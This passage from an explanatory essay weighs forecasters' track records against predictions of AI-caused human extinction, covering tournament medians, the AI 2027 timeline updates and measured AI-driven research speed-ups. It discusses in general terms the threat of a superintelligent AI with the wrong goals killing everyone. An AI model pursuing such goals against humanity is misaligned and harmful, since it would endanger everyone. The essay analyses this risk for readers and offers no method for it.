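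Yudkowsky's failed prediction that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 is fair evidence that he was overconfident, unlike the list of failed doomsdays. If the technology had arrived on time, people would have had time to notice and give him credit before any disaster.

People who predict wonderful futures have poor records too. One strict recount put the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent, though his admirers put it at 86 per cent for the same list of predictions. By similar grading, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent right and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. The worst of these forecasters applied a few big ideas, such as exponential growth, to every subject and rarely reviewed their mistakes. Better forecasters knew their subjects in depth and learned from their errors. Yudkowsky also relies heavily on a few big ideas, but he has publicly corrected himself about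 AlphaGo and transformers.

Bryan Caplan, who took the other side of Yudkowsky's end-of-the-world bet, scored 100 per cent on the same kind of grading, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions and making very cautious ones himself. This strategy wins bets because dramatic events seldom happen. His record is a good reason to trust him when someone predicts a revolution by next year, but it is weak evidence about whether a dramatic event will eventually happen.

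### Fast AI and lethal AI

The claim that AI will soon become extremely capable is separate from the claim that extremely capable AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky's best results, including the Olympiad, support the first claim, which is also where the superforecasters look weakest. Hadshar and the institute report that the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI in the tournament was 2060, while the experts' was 2046. Such an AI would have to pass a two-hour Turing test and do well at programming, among other things. The superforecasters also gave only a 1 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that general AI exists.

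One can estimate how much of the disagreement about extinction comes from different views on the speed of AI progress. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070.

| Median chance that humanity dies out | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
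| By 2100, if general AI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if general AI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

If someone proved to the superforecasters that general AI was coming by 2070, their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 would rise from 0.225 to 1 per cent, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. They would then have to multiply the odds by nearly 20,000 to reach Yudkowsky's 99.5 per cent. Part of that gap concerns whether general AI would lead to superintelligence, and part arises because Yudkowsky's figure isn't limited to this century. Most of the rest concerns whether superintelligence would kill everyone, and the superforecasters' mistakes about benchmarks have little bearing on that.

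80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reported that even some sceptics see a real chance of AI catastrophe in the next thousand years. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but centuries away should raise their estimate of the risk this century a great deal when progress speeds up.

Some forecasters changed their dates considerably during 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who defended the complaint about Metaculus's slow updates, belongs to the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable AI progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland,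 Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's dates had become only slightly earlier by August.

METR, which measures what AI systems can do, then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model. All of them now expect that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By "superhuman" they roughly mean that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI.

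Lifland and colleagues also say that companies are "not on track to align" such a system, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's second claim. But METR's measurement of how quickly a company does research doesn't support this warning, because a fast company might be good or bad at giving AI the right goals.

Faster AI progress can still make extinction more likely by leaving less time to prepare. Suppose a researcher thinks that people have a 20 per cent chance of learning to control superintelligence by 2028 and a 60 per cent chance by 2040, and that failure would be fatal. If she moves her date for superintelligence from 2040 to 2028, her chance of doom doubles from 40 to 80 per cent. Yudkowsky's estimate is already so high that it could hardly rise, and an optimist who thinks present training methods work would barely change theirs. How much someone should worry about faster progress therefore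 depends on how hard they think alignment is, and a record of predicting AI's speed doesn't settle how hard it is.
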